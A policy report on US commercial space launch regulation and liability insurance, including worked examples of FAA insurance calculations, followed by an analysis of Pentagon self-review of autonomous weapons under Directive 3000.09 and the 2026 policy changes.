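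The FAA office that licenses private launches is small for the job. In August 2024 it had 158 staff, about two-thirds of them working on licences, and a budget of around $42 million. It has usually had fewer staff than Congress authorised, partly because rocket companies want to hire the same engineers. New recruits can need two years of training before they can assess some applications. An industry group that advises the FAA complained in 2023 that the office lacked the expertise to judge new methods and so asked operators for ever more detailed paperwork. Outside contractors can help with the analysis, but only FAA staff can approve a licence.

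SpaceX also takes up much of the office's time. Dan Murray, then a senior FAA official, said that the company accounted for 80% of the office's overtime. William Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice-president, told the Senate in 2023 that the office's funding should double, and warned that the regulatory system was "at risk of collapse" as older licences moved to Part 450. Former FAA officials have suggested that operators pay fees towards the cost. Many in the industry object that fees would burden new companies and make American launches less competitive.

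### Industry's case

Most of the industry's complaints are about delay. Dave Cavossa, who led the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade body, told a House committee in 2024 that the talks before an application had become "an endless back-and-forth process" that lasted years for some companies. He said licensing cost millions of dollars per mission and that the uncertainty made it harder to raise money.

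FAA officials replied that the first applications under Part 450 were for new rockets and often incomplete, and that both sides would get faster with practice. Licensing times offer some support for this. By June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under the new rules and refused one, and only two of the eight had taken longer than 180 days. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, got its licence for the New Glenn rocket in 114 days.

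But those figures leave out the talks before the FAA accepts an application, which companies complain about most. The 180 days start only at acceptance, and the Congressional Research Service found no analysis of how long the earlier talks take on average. Mike French, a space policy consultant, has suggested a system like a chess clock to count the time each side holds the application, which would at least show who is causing the delay.

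### The 2026 proposals

President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation in August 2025 to reconsider Part 450, and the proposals came out between July and November 2026. Most of them are modest. The five announced in October would let companies apply electronically, combine three safety analyses into one submission and drop duplicate analyses, and would give them more freedom to show that another method is equally safe, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial*.

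Three more followed in November, with comments due by 9 December, as Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports:

- Operators could switch off the ability to abort for one phase of a flight and turn it back on later. At present they can stop relying on it only for the rest of the flight.
- Some spacecraft fall back to earth through natural decay, with nobody steering them. Their operators could skip the calculation of conditional expected casualties if they showed that the craft would break up enough to make a multiple-casualty event unlikely. The FAA reasons that the pieces would scatter over huge and mostly empty areas. It expects to save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work.
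- When a rocket goes off course, it may hurt people because the operator aborts the flight or because the rocket flies on. Some applicants calculated a figure for each outcome and others calculated only one. The FAA would require a single average of the two.

The last change would average the outcomes, so a mild one could offset a bad one. If aborted flights scored 0.002 and flights that strayed scored 0.014, the second figure would exceed the limit of 0.01 by itself, but an equal mix of the two would average 0.008 and pass. The new test would be looser than two separate calculations, although it could be stricter for applicants who had been counting only the milder outcome. None of the November proposals changes the basic limits on collective and individual risk.

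The July proposal goes much further. It would let the FAA waive requirements under 13 environmental and natural resource laws, including the Endangered Species Act, for qualifying launches, re-entries and launch sites (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). That could remove much of the fifth part of the licence review. Flying reports that the FAA blames the present rules for "needless delays" and says more frequent launches would help American innovation and national security.

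The FAA relies on a clause in the launch law that the California Attorney General (2026) quotes in a comment on the proposal. It allows the Secretary of Transportation to drop a requirement of another federal law from the licence process if it is not needed to protect the public, property, national security or foreign policy. On the FAA's reading, the Secretary could drop a rule that protects turtle nests near a launch pad, because it serves none of those purposes. Earthjustice (2026), writing for conservation groups, argues that the plain language of the law gives the FAA no such power, and calls the proposal "ill-advised, unsupported, and illegal in multiple respects". Aviation-safety advocates also object, because more launches would mean more debris and more disruption for airliners.

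The critics can point to other signs of lighter regulation. In January the FAA (2026) withdrew a proposal to limit the debris that upper stages leave in orbit, saying it wanted to consider the comments further. In a waiver policy that took effect in May, the FAA (2026) notes that it can waive even the need for a licence in certain circumstances, if doing so is in the public interest.

The industry has the better case on paperwork. A second analysis of the same hazard adds no protection if the first is good, and engineers who spend less time on duplicates can spend more on the calculations that matter. The critics have a stronger case on the July waiver, because the government should try hiring more reviewers to speed up a slow environmental review before it drops the review. The US Department of Transportation has announced a hiring drive for the licensing office and plans a larger overhaul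 of the rules in 2027.

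## Who pays when a private launch harms outsiders

When a licensed launch kills people or destroys property on the ground, the operator's insurer pays first. The US government may pay next, if Congress appropriates the money. The legally liable party, usually the operator, owes the rest. Congress set this order in 1988, and as far as the public record shows, no accident has required payment beyond the insurance.

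### Three layers of money

Section 50914 of title 51 of the U.S. Code requires a launch operator to be able to pay claims by third parties for death, injury and property damage, and claims by the government for damage to its own property. The operator can meet this requirement with insurance or by other means, such as putting money in escrow. The FAA sets the amount for each type of claim at the maximum probable loss, up to $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property. It must accept less if that much insurance is not available on the world market at a reasonable cost.

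Under Section 50915, the government may pay third-party claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in January 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) put that ceiling at $3.1 billion for 2017. Consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since then, so the ceiling is now about $4 billion.

Above the ceiling, the law neither requires insurance nor limits what the liable party owes.

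These sections only set out who pays once a claim succeeds. A homeowner in Florida still has to reach a settlement or win in federal court, since only federal courts can hear the case. If the homeowner lived in Mexico, the Mexican government could claim under the Liability Convention instead.

The government's share also covers only licensed launches and re-entries. It doesn't cover flights under FAA permits, which are separate from licences, or what a spacecraft does in orbit between launch and re-entry.

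### How the FAA sets the insurance

The safety rules limit expected casualties, but an average is little help in deciding how much insurance to require, because one launch might endanger two people fairly often and another might endanger 200 people very rarely. The FAA therefore estimates how likely each size of disaster is. The FAA (2021) describes the method in a report to Congress, and GAO explains how the agency turns the result into dollars:

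1. A computer simulates thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable kind of failure at every stage of the flight. For each accident it predicts where the fragments land and how many people they kill or seriously injure.
2. The FAA adds up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.
3. It finds the number of casualties that has a 1 in 10 million chance of being reached.
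4. It multiplies that number by $3 million and adds 25% for property damage.

Under Part 440, the FAA's insurance regulations, a third-party loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For government property, and for government staff who work on the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, so the insurance for them leaves out rarer accidents. The FAA's reason is that the government accepts more risk in supporting a launch than bystanders do.

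Suppose the simulation for the Brazilian weather satellite's launch from Cape Canaveral gave these invented results:

| Casualties | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 24 | 1 in 10 million |
| 60 | 1 in 100 million |

The FAA would use the third row:

24 × $3 million × 1.25 = $90 million

The launch company would need $90 million of third-party cover, which is a typical amount. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) found an average of about $99 million across active licences, with a range from $23 million to $267 million. The five licences the FAA issued in 2016 averaged about $51 million. Most operators therefore insure far less than the $500 million that dominated the argument in Congress. Brokers and an insurer told GAO in 2012 that premiums were about 1% of the cover or less, which would be about $900,000 or less for this launch.

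The FAA has 90 days to set the amount once it has the information it needs. According to the eCFR, it can change the amount until the licensed activity ends if new facts come in.

### One accident at three sizes

The rocket veers off course and breaks up, dropping debris on a coastal town in Florida. Courts find the launch company liable for carelessness. The table shows who pays if the required insurance is $90 million and the government's ceiling is $4 billion.

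| Successful claims | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress votes the full amount | Company still owes | Company owes if Congress votes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $800 million | $90 million | $710 million | $0 | $710 million |
| $5 billion | $90 million | $4 billion | $910 million | $4.91 billion |

The $60 million accident costs the taxpayer nothing. In the $800 million accident, the company depends on Congress to pay. A small rocket firm that suddenly owed $710 million would probably go bankrupt, leaving the townspeople to share its assets. The $5 billion accident might well bankrupt the company even if Congress paid its share in full.

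If the town were in Mexico, the United States would owe Mexico compensation for the whole $800 million under the Liability Convention. The operator's policy has to protect the government too, so the insurer should still cover the first $90 million. The United States would owe the other $710 million regardless of any vote in Congress, although the government would still have to find the money.

### Losses among the participants

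The accident also destroys the satellite. Its Brazilian owner cannot sue the launch company, however careless the company was, because the licence requires cross-waivers among the company, its customers and all their contractors. Each bears its own property losses and takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees. The waivers also rule out subrogation, in which an insurer pays its client and then sues whoever caused the loss, so the satellite's insurer cannot recover its money from the company that built the faulty engine.

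The government also signs a cross-waiver, but it gives up only claims above the insurance required for its property. If the explosion does $70 million of damage to Space Force equipment at the Cape and the required insurance is $40 million, the insurer pays $40 million and the government bears the other $30 million.

Outsiders sign no waivers, so they keep all their claims. If the townspeople sue the engine maker and the Space Force along with the launch company, the same $90 million policy covers all three, because section 50914 requires it to protect the government, the customer and everyone's contractors. Insurers call these extra parties additional insureds. The government pays nothing for this protection. The arrangement also helps victims, who don't have to work out which of a dozen companies made the fatal mistake and whether it was insured.

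It is not always obvious who counts as an outsider. The FAA treats government staff who help with a launch as third parties, so possible injuries to them can raise the amount an operator must insure. *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a set of industry recommendations that the FAA requested from the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, objects to this, arguing that Congress meant the government to take responsibility for its own people. Space tourists sign waivers, but two insurers and a legal expert told GAO in 2012 that the waivers did not bind the tourists' heirs. Those heirs could bring very large claims, because courts base damages partly on lost earnings and people who can afford a trip to space tend to earn a lot.

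### Wilful misconduct

The government cannot pay any part of a claim that results from the operator's wilful misconduct. The indemnity would probably not apply if managers launched knowing that the abort system was not working, but it would apply if a technician had accidentally miswired the system. Because the indemnity covers ordinary carelessness, some people worry that it weakens the incentive to be careful.

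The exclusion punishes the operator but may hurt the victims more. The townspeople would have the same injuries whether the managers were reckless or the technician was clumsy, but in the $800 million accident they could lose access to $710 million because of what the managers knew.

If the required insurance doesn't cover a claim because of an exclusion common in these policies, such as one for nuclear material, the Secretary of Transportation may have the government pay that claim from the first dollar.

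### A promise that depends on Congress

The government's layer is closer to a promise to ask Congress for money than to an insurance policy, though launch companies often speak of it as one. Under the FAA regulation, in the eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the government pays only "to the extent provided in an appropriation law" or in other legislation that provides for payment.

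The caution comes from American budget law. The Anti-Deficiency Act stops federal agencies from taking on open-ended debts that Congress has not funded, unless a statute specifically allows it. According to GAO's 2012 report, the government has no legal liability under the launch law until Congress appropriates the money, so the potential cost does not appear in the federal budget. This made the indemnity easier to enact but left victims and operators without a guarantee of payment.

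Under section 50915, if claims after a disaster look likely to exceed the required insurance, the Secretary of Transportation must investigate the damage and report to Congress. Once a court determination indicates that liability may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan with the total claims, suggested sources of money and any legislation it needs. If the plan needs new money or legal authority, the Senate must consider it within 60 days of continuous session, with at most ten hours of debate and no amendments. These deadlines don't bind the House, and neither chamber has to approve the plan.

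The government also has some control over the claims. It must receive notice of them and a chance to help defend against them, and the Secretary must approve any settlement that uses public money. The Secretary can withhold an unreasonable payment, but must accept an amount set by a final court decision.

The ceiling on payments rises with inflation, but a compensation plan for a single accident may not exceed $1.5 billion in today's money. In the $5 billion accident, the plan could provide only $1.5 billion of the possible $4 billion. The company would owe $3.41 billion unless Congress had already appropriated more or passed a separate law.

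Some insurers told GAO that they expected the government to pay. They are probably right about a disaster in Florida, where refusing would bankrupt an American company and leave American families uncompensated. But Congress could delay or approve only part of the money, and the victims could not sue to force it to pay.

### An expiry date that keeps moving

Congress has extended the indemnity nine times since 1999 alone, according to the amendment history in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Some extensions lasted one year, while the longest, in 2015, added almost nine years. Congress twice let the expiry date pass, at the end of 2012 and of 2013, and extended the indemnity in the middle of the following January each time.

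The indemnity was due to expire again in September 2025, but a defence bill extended it to September 2028, SpaceNews reported. The indemnity covers a licence if the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028, even if the rocket flies later.

If Congress did let the indemnity lapse, the government's layer of coverage would disappear, but operators would still have to buy the required insurance and most of the cross-waivers would continue. The company in the $800 million accident would owe the $710 million itself, as shown in the last column of the table.

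Without the indemnity, operators could replace part of the lost protection with private insurance. Industry representatives told GAO in 2012 that insurers would generally sell up to $500 million of cover per launch, several times what the FAA usually requires. They also warned that one large loss could quickly raise prices and reduce the amount of cover available. Launch companies and their customers expected American launches to become more expensive without the indemnity, but GAO could not tell whether the increase would drive customers to foreign rockets.

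### Are the loss estimates any good?

If the FAA's estimates are right, the indemnity costs taxpayers an average of less than $400 per launch. The FAA puts the chance that claims will exceed the insurance at no more than 1 in 10 million, and the most the government could then pay is about $4 billion. If the real chance were 1 in 10,000, the average cost could be as high as $400,000 per launch.

GAO's 2012 report found three main weaknesses in the FAA's estimates. The FAA had valued each casualty at $3 million since 1988. It added a flat 50% to the cost of casualties to cover property damage. It also worked from a single accident scenario, while insurers had long used computers to simulate tens of thousands of possible disasters. One modelling expert thought the FAA's approach might seriously understate the number of casualties in a very rare accident.

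FAA officials replied that their method was conservative and that every alternative they had tried gave lower figures. GAO could not check this because nobody had written the analyses down. Outside experts disagreed about whether better modelling was possible. One thought the science of rocket accidents lagged too far behind that of hurricanes for the results to be credible. Another blamed the lack of better models on the indemnity, arguing that insurers would have built them if they had carried the risk.

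The FAA fixed much of this. By 2016 it had replaced the single scenario with the simulations described above, and it later cut the addition for property from 50% to 25% of the casualty estimate after tests showed that the old figure was too high. A flat percentage can still badly underestimate property damage. If a rocket hit an empty launch complex next door, it might destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment without injuring anyone, and the addition for property would then be zero.

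The $3 million figure has proved much harder to change. It was generous in 1988, when juries often awarded around $1 million for a death in a transport accident. A research institute hired by the FAA later recommended raising it to between $5 million and $6 million. FAA officials told GAO in 2021 that the agency and its industry advisers had agreed on $5 million but had postponed the change until they could revise the rest of Part 440. In March 2024 the rulemaking committee recommended leaving the figure at $3 million.

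The committee also wanted to change the probability threshold from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. In its 1996 proposal for the rules, the FAA had reasoned that a launch from a federal range had no more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of hurting an outsider, so a threshold at that level would produce a maximum probable loss of zero. Congress clearly wanted operators to buy some insurance, so the FAA chose a threshold that would require it. The committee complained that this had nothing to do with actuarial science.

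These choices make a large difference to the Brazilian satellite's launch:

| Assumptions | Required insurance | Government's share of an $800 million accident |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | $90 million | $710 million |
| $6 million per casualty | $180 million | $620 million |
| 1 in 1 million threshold | $37.5 million | $762.5 million |

The committee is right that the present threshold is arbitrary, but that doesn't make 1 in 1 million a better one. Its members came from the aerospace and aviation industries, and lower requirements would save operators money. The committee was reasonably worried about small rocket companies, for which insurance is a larger part of the cost of each flight. It also complained, fairly, that the FAA had refused it full access to a contractor's reports on the method, so operators could not check the figures that determined their insurance.

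The case for raising the $3 million value of a casualty is stronger. That figure has stayed the same for almost four decades, although Congress linked the government's ceiling to inflation. Had it risen with consumer prices, it would now be about $8 million. Each year it stays fixed, a little more of the risk moves from operators to taxpayers without a vote.

GAO returned to the subject in 2018 and recommended that the FAA re-examine the thresholds, work out what the new method cost operators and taxpayers, consult the industry and insurers properly, and set a date for guidance on which modelling tools to use. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open after the FAA set up the rulemaking committee in March 2023. The FAA usually explained that it had more urgent work, including launch applications and its new safety rules.

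### How other countries divide the loss

China, France and Russia offer more protection on paper. GAO found in 2012 that each required a fixed amount of insurance and promised to cover third-party claims above it without limit:

| Country | Government cover began above | Limit on government cover |
|---|---|---|
| China | $100 million | None |
| France | €60 million (then about $75 million) | None |
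| Russia | $80 million for small Start rockets, $300 million for Soyuz and Proton | None |
| United States | The maximum probable loss, $99 million on average | $1.5 billion in 1989 money |

The American ceiling matters only in a very large accident. In the $5 billion accident, an American company would have to pay $910 million that a French operator could expect its government to cover. In the $800 million accident, the American company would be better off than a Russian Soyuz operator, whose insurance would have to cover the first $300 million. Nobody had tested any of these governments' promises when GAO compared them.

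Britain caps the operator's liability rather than the government's. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, a British operator must indemnify the government against claims arising from its flights. The 2018 Act allowed the licence to cap that obligation, and the Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025 requires it to. If another country claims more than the cap from Britain, the taxpayer pays the difference.

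A British operator knows before launch the most it could owe its own government. An American operator has no such figure, because it is liable for claims above the government's ceiling and could be liable for claims well below it if Congress refused to pay. The British approach is better for companies and their investors, but the American one at least leaves some of the cost of the worst accidents with the company that caused them, for as long as it can pay.

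### What the claims record can show

In 2012 GAO found that no commercial launch anywhere had produced a third-party claim large enough to reach the share covered by a government. According to the FAA, insurers had paid nothing on American commercial launches. They had paid for some damage from government flights. A failed Air Force launch caused about $30 million of property damage, and the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 caused about $1.2 million.

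As of March 2024, the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee counted roughly 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public. Some failed launches had led to liability claims, but these came to a small fraction of the required insurance.

Starship has since dropped debris on or near several countries. The redactions that Vogell and Philip found in the FAA's records make it hard for outsiders to estimate the damage from the 2025 explosions. Debris from the November 2026 explosion reached a turtle-nesting beach, and Mexico may try to have SpaceX's launch site moved, according to YAC News' *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026). That would be a serious dispute, but Mexico would not be claiming more money than SpaceX's insurers can pay. The Texas homeowners' lawsuit over cracked walls would also have to grow enormously before the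 government's layer of coverage applied.

Small claims can be settled privately, so some since 2024 may have gone unnoticed. A claim that exceeded the insurance would be much harder to miss, because the Secretary of Transportation would have to report to Congress and the President might have to send it a compensation plan. Nothing in the reporting on Starship suggests that either has happened, so the government's layer of coverage still appears to be untested.

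As with the safety limits, a clean record is weak evidence that the FAA has set the insurance correctly. Even if each of the 676 licensed launches and re-entries up to 2023 had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing losses above the insured amount, a thousand times the intended risk, there would still have been about a 93% chance that none did.

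## The case for leaving safety review to the armed forces

The FAA neither buys nor flies the rockets it licenses, but weapons have no such outside regulator. When the US armed forces buy a drone that picks its own targets, the Defense Department writes the safety rules, runs the tests and decides whether troops may use it. Administrations of both parties have kept this arrangement, and there are good reasons for it.

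### Why the armed forces?

The President and Congress control the armed forces, and commanders answer to them for each attack. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, describes public trust in the military as rooted in "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". An outside regulator would complicate that chain. If it approved a drone that later killed the wrong people, the regulator and the commander could argue over whether the fault lay in the drone's approval or its use.

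The need for secret intelligence strengthens the argument. A weapon's safety depends partly on what the enemy does to it, so testers need to know how the enemy jams signals and what its decoys look like. The armed forces already have this intelligence. A civilian agency could get security clearances, but would still rely on the military to tell it what to test against.

The military also decides where and for how long to use a weapon, and trains the operators. These choices can matter more to safety than the weapon's design. A drone that attacks radar transmitters may be safe enough over the open sea but far too dangerous beside an airport. Albader argues that the state is responsible for what its forces do, even if a malfunction was the cause.

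Rejecting a weapon can also lead to deaths. Suppose an automatic gun would save about 20 soldiers a year at a base under regular drone attack, but would mistakenly shoot down a friendly aircraft once every ten years and kill two people. A regulator that counted only the gun's mistakes would count an average of 0.2 deaths a year. The armed forces would also count the 20 deaths they expect each year without the gun. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that AI-enabled weapons are a necessity in Ukraine because jamming can disrupt drones that depend on a remote pilot.

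### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

The strictest checks apply to autonomous weapons. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier is only semi-autonomous. The radar-hunting Harpy is autonomous because its operator chooses a type of target rather than a particular one. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it becomes available for operational use.

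| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow for it |
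| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for new conditions that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

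Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, stressed that the policy did not cover the laboratory work and field experiments that come before the first approval (Breaking Defense, 2023). The most advanced American programmes were then still at that stage.

Four groups of weapons need no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them;
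- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The defensive exemptions make sense when a missile is seconds away, but defensive weapons can kill the wrong people. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Exempt weapons still require testing and legal review.

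The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals required by Directive 3000.09 "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive. It is therefore narrower than it looks, though Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group, calls it a significant loophole. Lawmakers have also drafted rules requiring notification of these waivers, which AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces.

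It is hard to tell how well the approvals work. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. The United States may have built no weapon that needed it, or the exemptions may have covered everything it built. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 update, it said it was committed to being "a transparent global leader" on military AI policy. Later that year officials repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any specific weapon, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports. They were still largely silent in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

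The armed forces have a fair reason to keep some details of safety review secret, since an enemy could use a list of reviewed weapons to learn what to expect. But they could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without naming any weapons.

### How the military tests a weapon

Suppose the Army wants its own drone for hunting radar transmitters. Engineers first check that the software and hardware meet the specification. Testers then run developmental tests under controlled conditions to find faults. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the drone in realistic conditions, against opponents who try to jam or deceive it. Testers have to look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected. If the drone cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or prompt the operator for instructions.

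After the first operational tests, any change to the drone needs further testing to confirm that it has not weakened its safety features. For example, if an update lets the drone search while flying in formation, testers have to examine that mode separately.

The directive sets no numerical limit like the FAA's 1 in 10,000 expected casualties. Instead, it gives the armed forces the goal of reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't contain any. The military can reply that one number would not suit every case, since an error rate that is tolerable against warships in mid-ocean would be appalling in a city. That is a good argument against a single limit, but not against having several, one for each kind of place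 and target.

The most independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 so that the people who developed a weapon would not also judge its trials. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from about 94 staff to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did. The office kept the same duties under the directive, which requires it to oversee standards for operational testing, approve the test plans of major programmes and judge whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard.

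### The legal weapons review

In the weapons review, military lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. A drone that could not tell a radar transmitter from a mobile phone mast would probably fail the last test. But the review only covers legality, and a lawful weapon can still make too many mistakes for a sensible army to want it.

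Most American allies have a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to decide whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under Defense Department policy instead. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed forces intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

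Article 36 doesn't oblige a state to publish the result of its weapons review or let anyone else check it. Robinson notes in *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* that some scholars and policymakers want reviewers to look more closely at algorithms and how they reach decisions. An algorithm is harder to review than a bullet because its effects depend on the data it receives, so the lawyers need test results from conditions close to those of war.

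### Software that recommends targets

The software that flagged the wrong house as an enemy command post probably would not have needed senior approval. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and it is hard to call a program that shows recommendations on a screen at headquarters a weapon. If engineers built the same program into a drone, the drone would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon, a category that includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. It would then need the directive's testing and legal review, but still not senior approval.

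The directive also excludes cyber tools because other policies already govern them, as Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Decision-support software gets a lighter review. A Pentagon instruction on military software that took effect in September 2026 requires each part of the department to identify the risks of its AI tools, check before deployment that the tools meet performance benchmarks, and monitor them in use. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions. These rules are sensible, but the organisation that wants the tool also decides what the risks are and whether it has dealt with them.

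The military replies that a person still decides whether to attack, and that the law of armed conflict applies to that decision however the target was found. Sending every mapping program to three senior officials would also be absurd. But a person with only a few minutes and no other source of information may add little to the software's output. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

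*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the present definitions. Either approach could work if it covered tools that recommend what to attack and left out the rest. The gap in coverage of these tools matters more than the gaps in the rules for autonomous weapons, because the most capable commercial models are more likely to be giving advice than firing weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any of these models inside an autonomous weapon.

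In Britain, whether a program gets a review depends less on whether somebody calls it a weapon. The Ministry of Defence's main AI rules, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, cover AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. Teams have to assess risks over a system's whole life, and the main branches of the ministry each have a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. Britain is also bound by Article 36, whose phrase "means or method of warfare" may well cover targeting software. The ministry still reviews its own systems, however.

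### The 2026 changes

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

The memo's public text does not do that. It never mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09. In June the President ordered the department to update the directive, so it was evidently still in force. The memo also has a classified annex, which might differ, but Human Rights Watch offers no evidence that it does.

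The group's wider worry is better founded. In the memo, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and tells it to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements, probably including parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy. Hegseth also orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The requirement for human judgment survived, but other officials gained the power to weaken the checks that support it.

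NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also cancelled National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, and ordered a replacement policy on governing such systems. It does more than deregulate, since it also requires testing to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, calls for standard test methods within 120 days, and sets out plans for a range for trying out national security uses of AI.

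Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the President signed it (Gallego, 2026). He warned that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. A Senate panel has since approved rules of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Statutory rules would be harder to remove, since neither the Secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive them without Congress's permission.

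### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the argument is about whether to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and what that would mean. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The United States uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could allow a low level of judgment for a weapon that defends a ship.

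The group of experts that runs the talks was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. A new treaty would bind the United States only if it joined, and even then each state would probably still do its own checking. The treaty would mainly give the Pentagon's reviewers an outside standard, which they now lack.

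### A buyer that checks its own purchases

The officials who approve autonomous weapons and write the testing guidance may be conscientious, but their superiors have told them to hurry. The under secretary for acquisition, who oversees weapons buying, is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is fielded. The under secretary for research and engineering must approve it before development. Under the January memo, that official also sets up the Barrier Removal Board and receives monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the memo now requires it to measure how quickly the department deploys AI.

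The military's best reply is that its own troops are nearest when a drone goes wrong, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs represents the people who will have to use it. The approvers also rank well above the managers of any one programme, and a working group that includes lawyers and testers advises them. Congress can hold them to account.

This argument is convincing for accidents that kill American soldiers, but less so for those that kill foreign civilians. Foreign civilians have no vote in Congress and no seat on the working group, whose members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel. In the example of the automatic gun, the armed forces had good reason to count the 20 soldiers it would save. If its mistakes killed villagers instead of friendly aircrew, they would be weighing their own soldiers' lives against those of strangers. The FAA also has a conflict of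 interest, because it both promotes and regulates commercial launches, but it does not need the rockets for its own use.

### Updates that arrive faster than reviews

Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This works well for a new warhead or type of target but less well for AI models, because a new version can perform better on average and worse in a situation nobody tested. The service that owns the weapon judges whether the change is substantial, and it need not ask the working group.

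Under the January memo, new commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, which makes this harder. This applies to AI suppliers in general, not just to weapons suppliers. If a supplier released a model every three months, the department would have to test and install four a year, with 30 days for each. Two rounds of senior approval would hardly fit into that time, so the department would be under pressure to treat each new model as a minor change.

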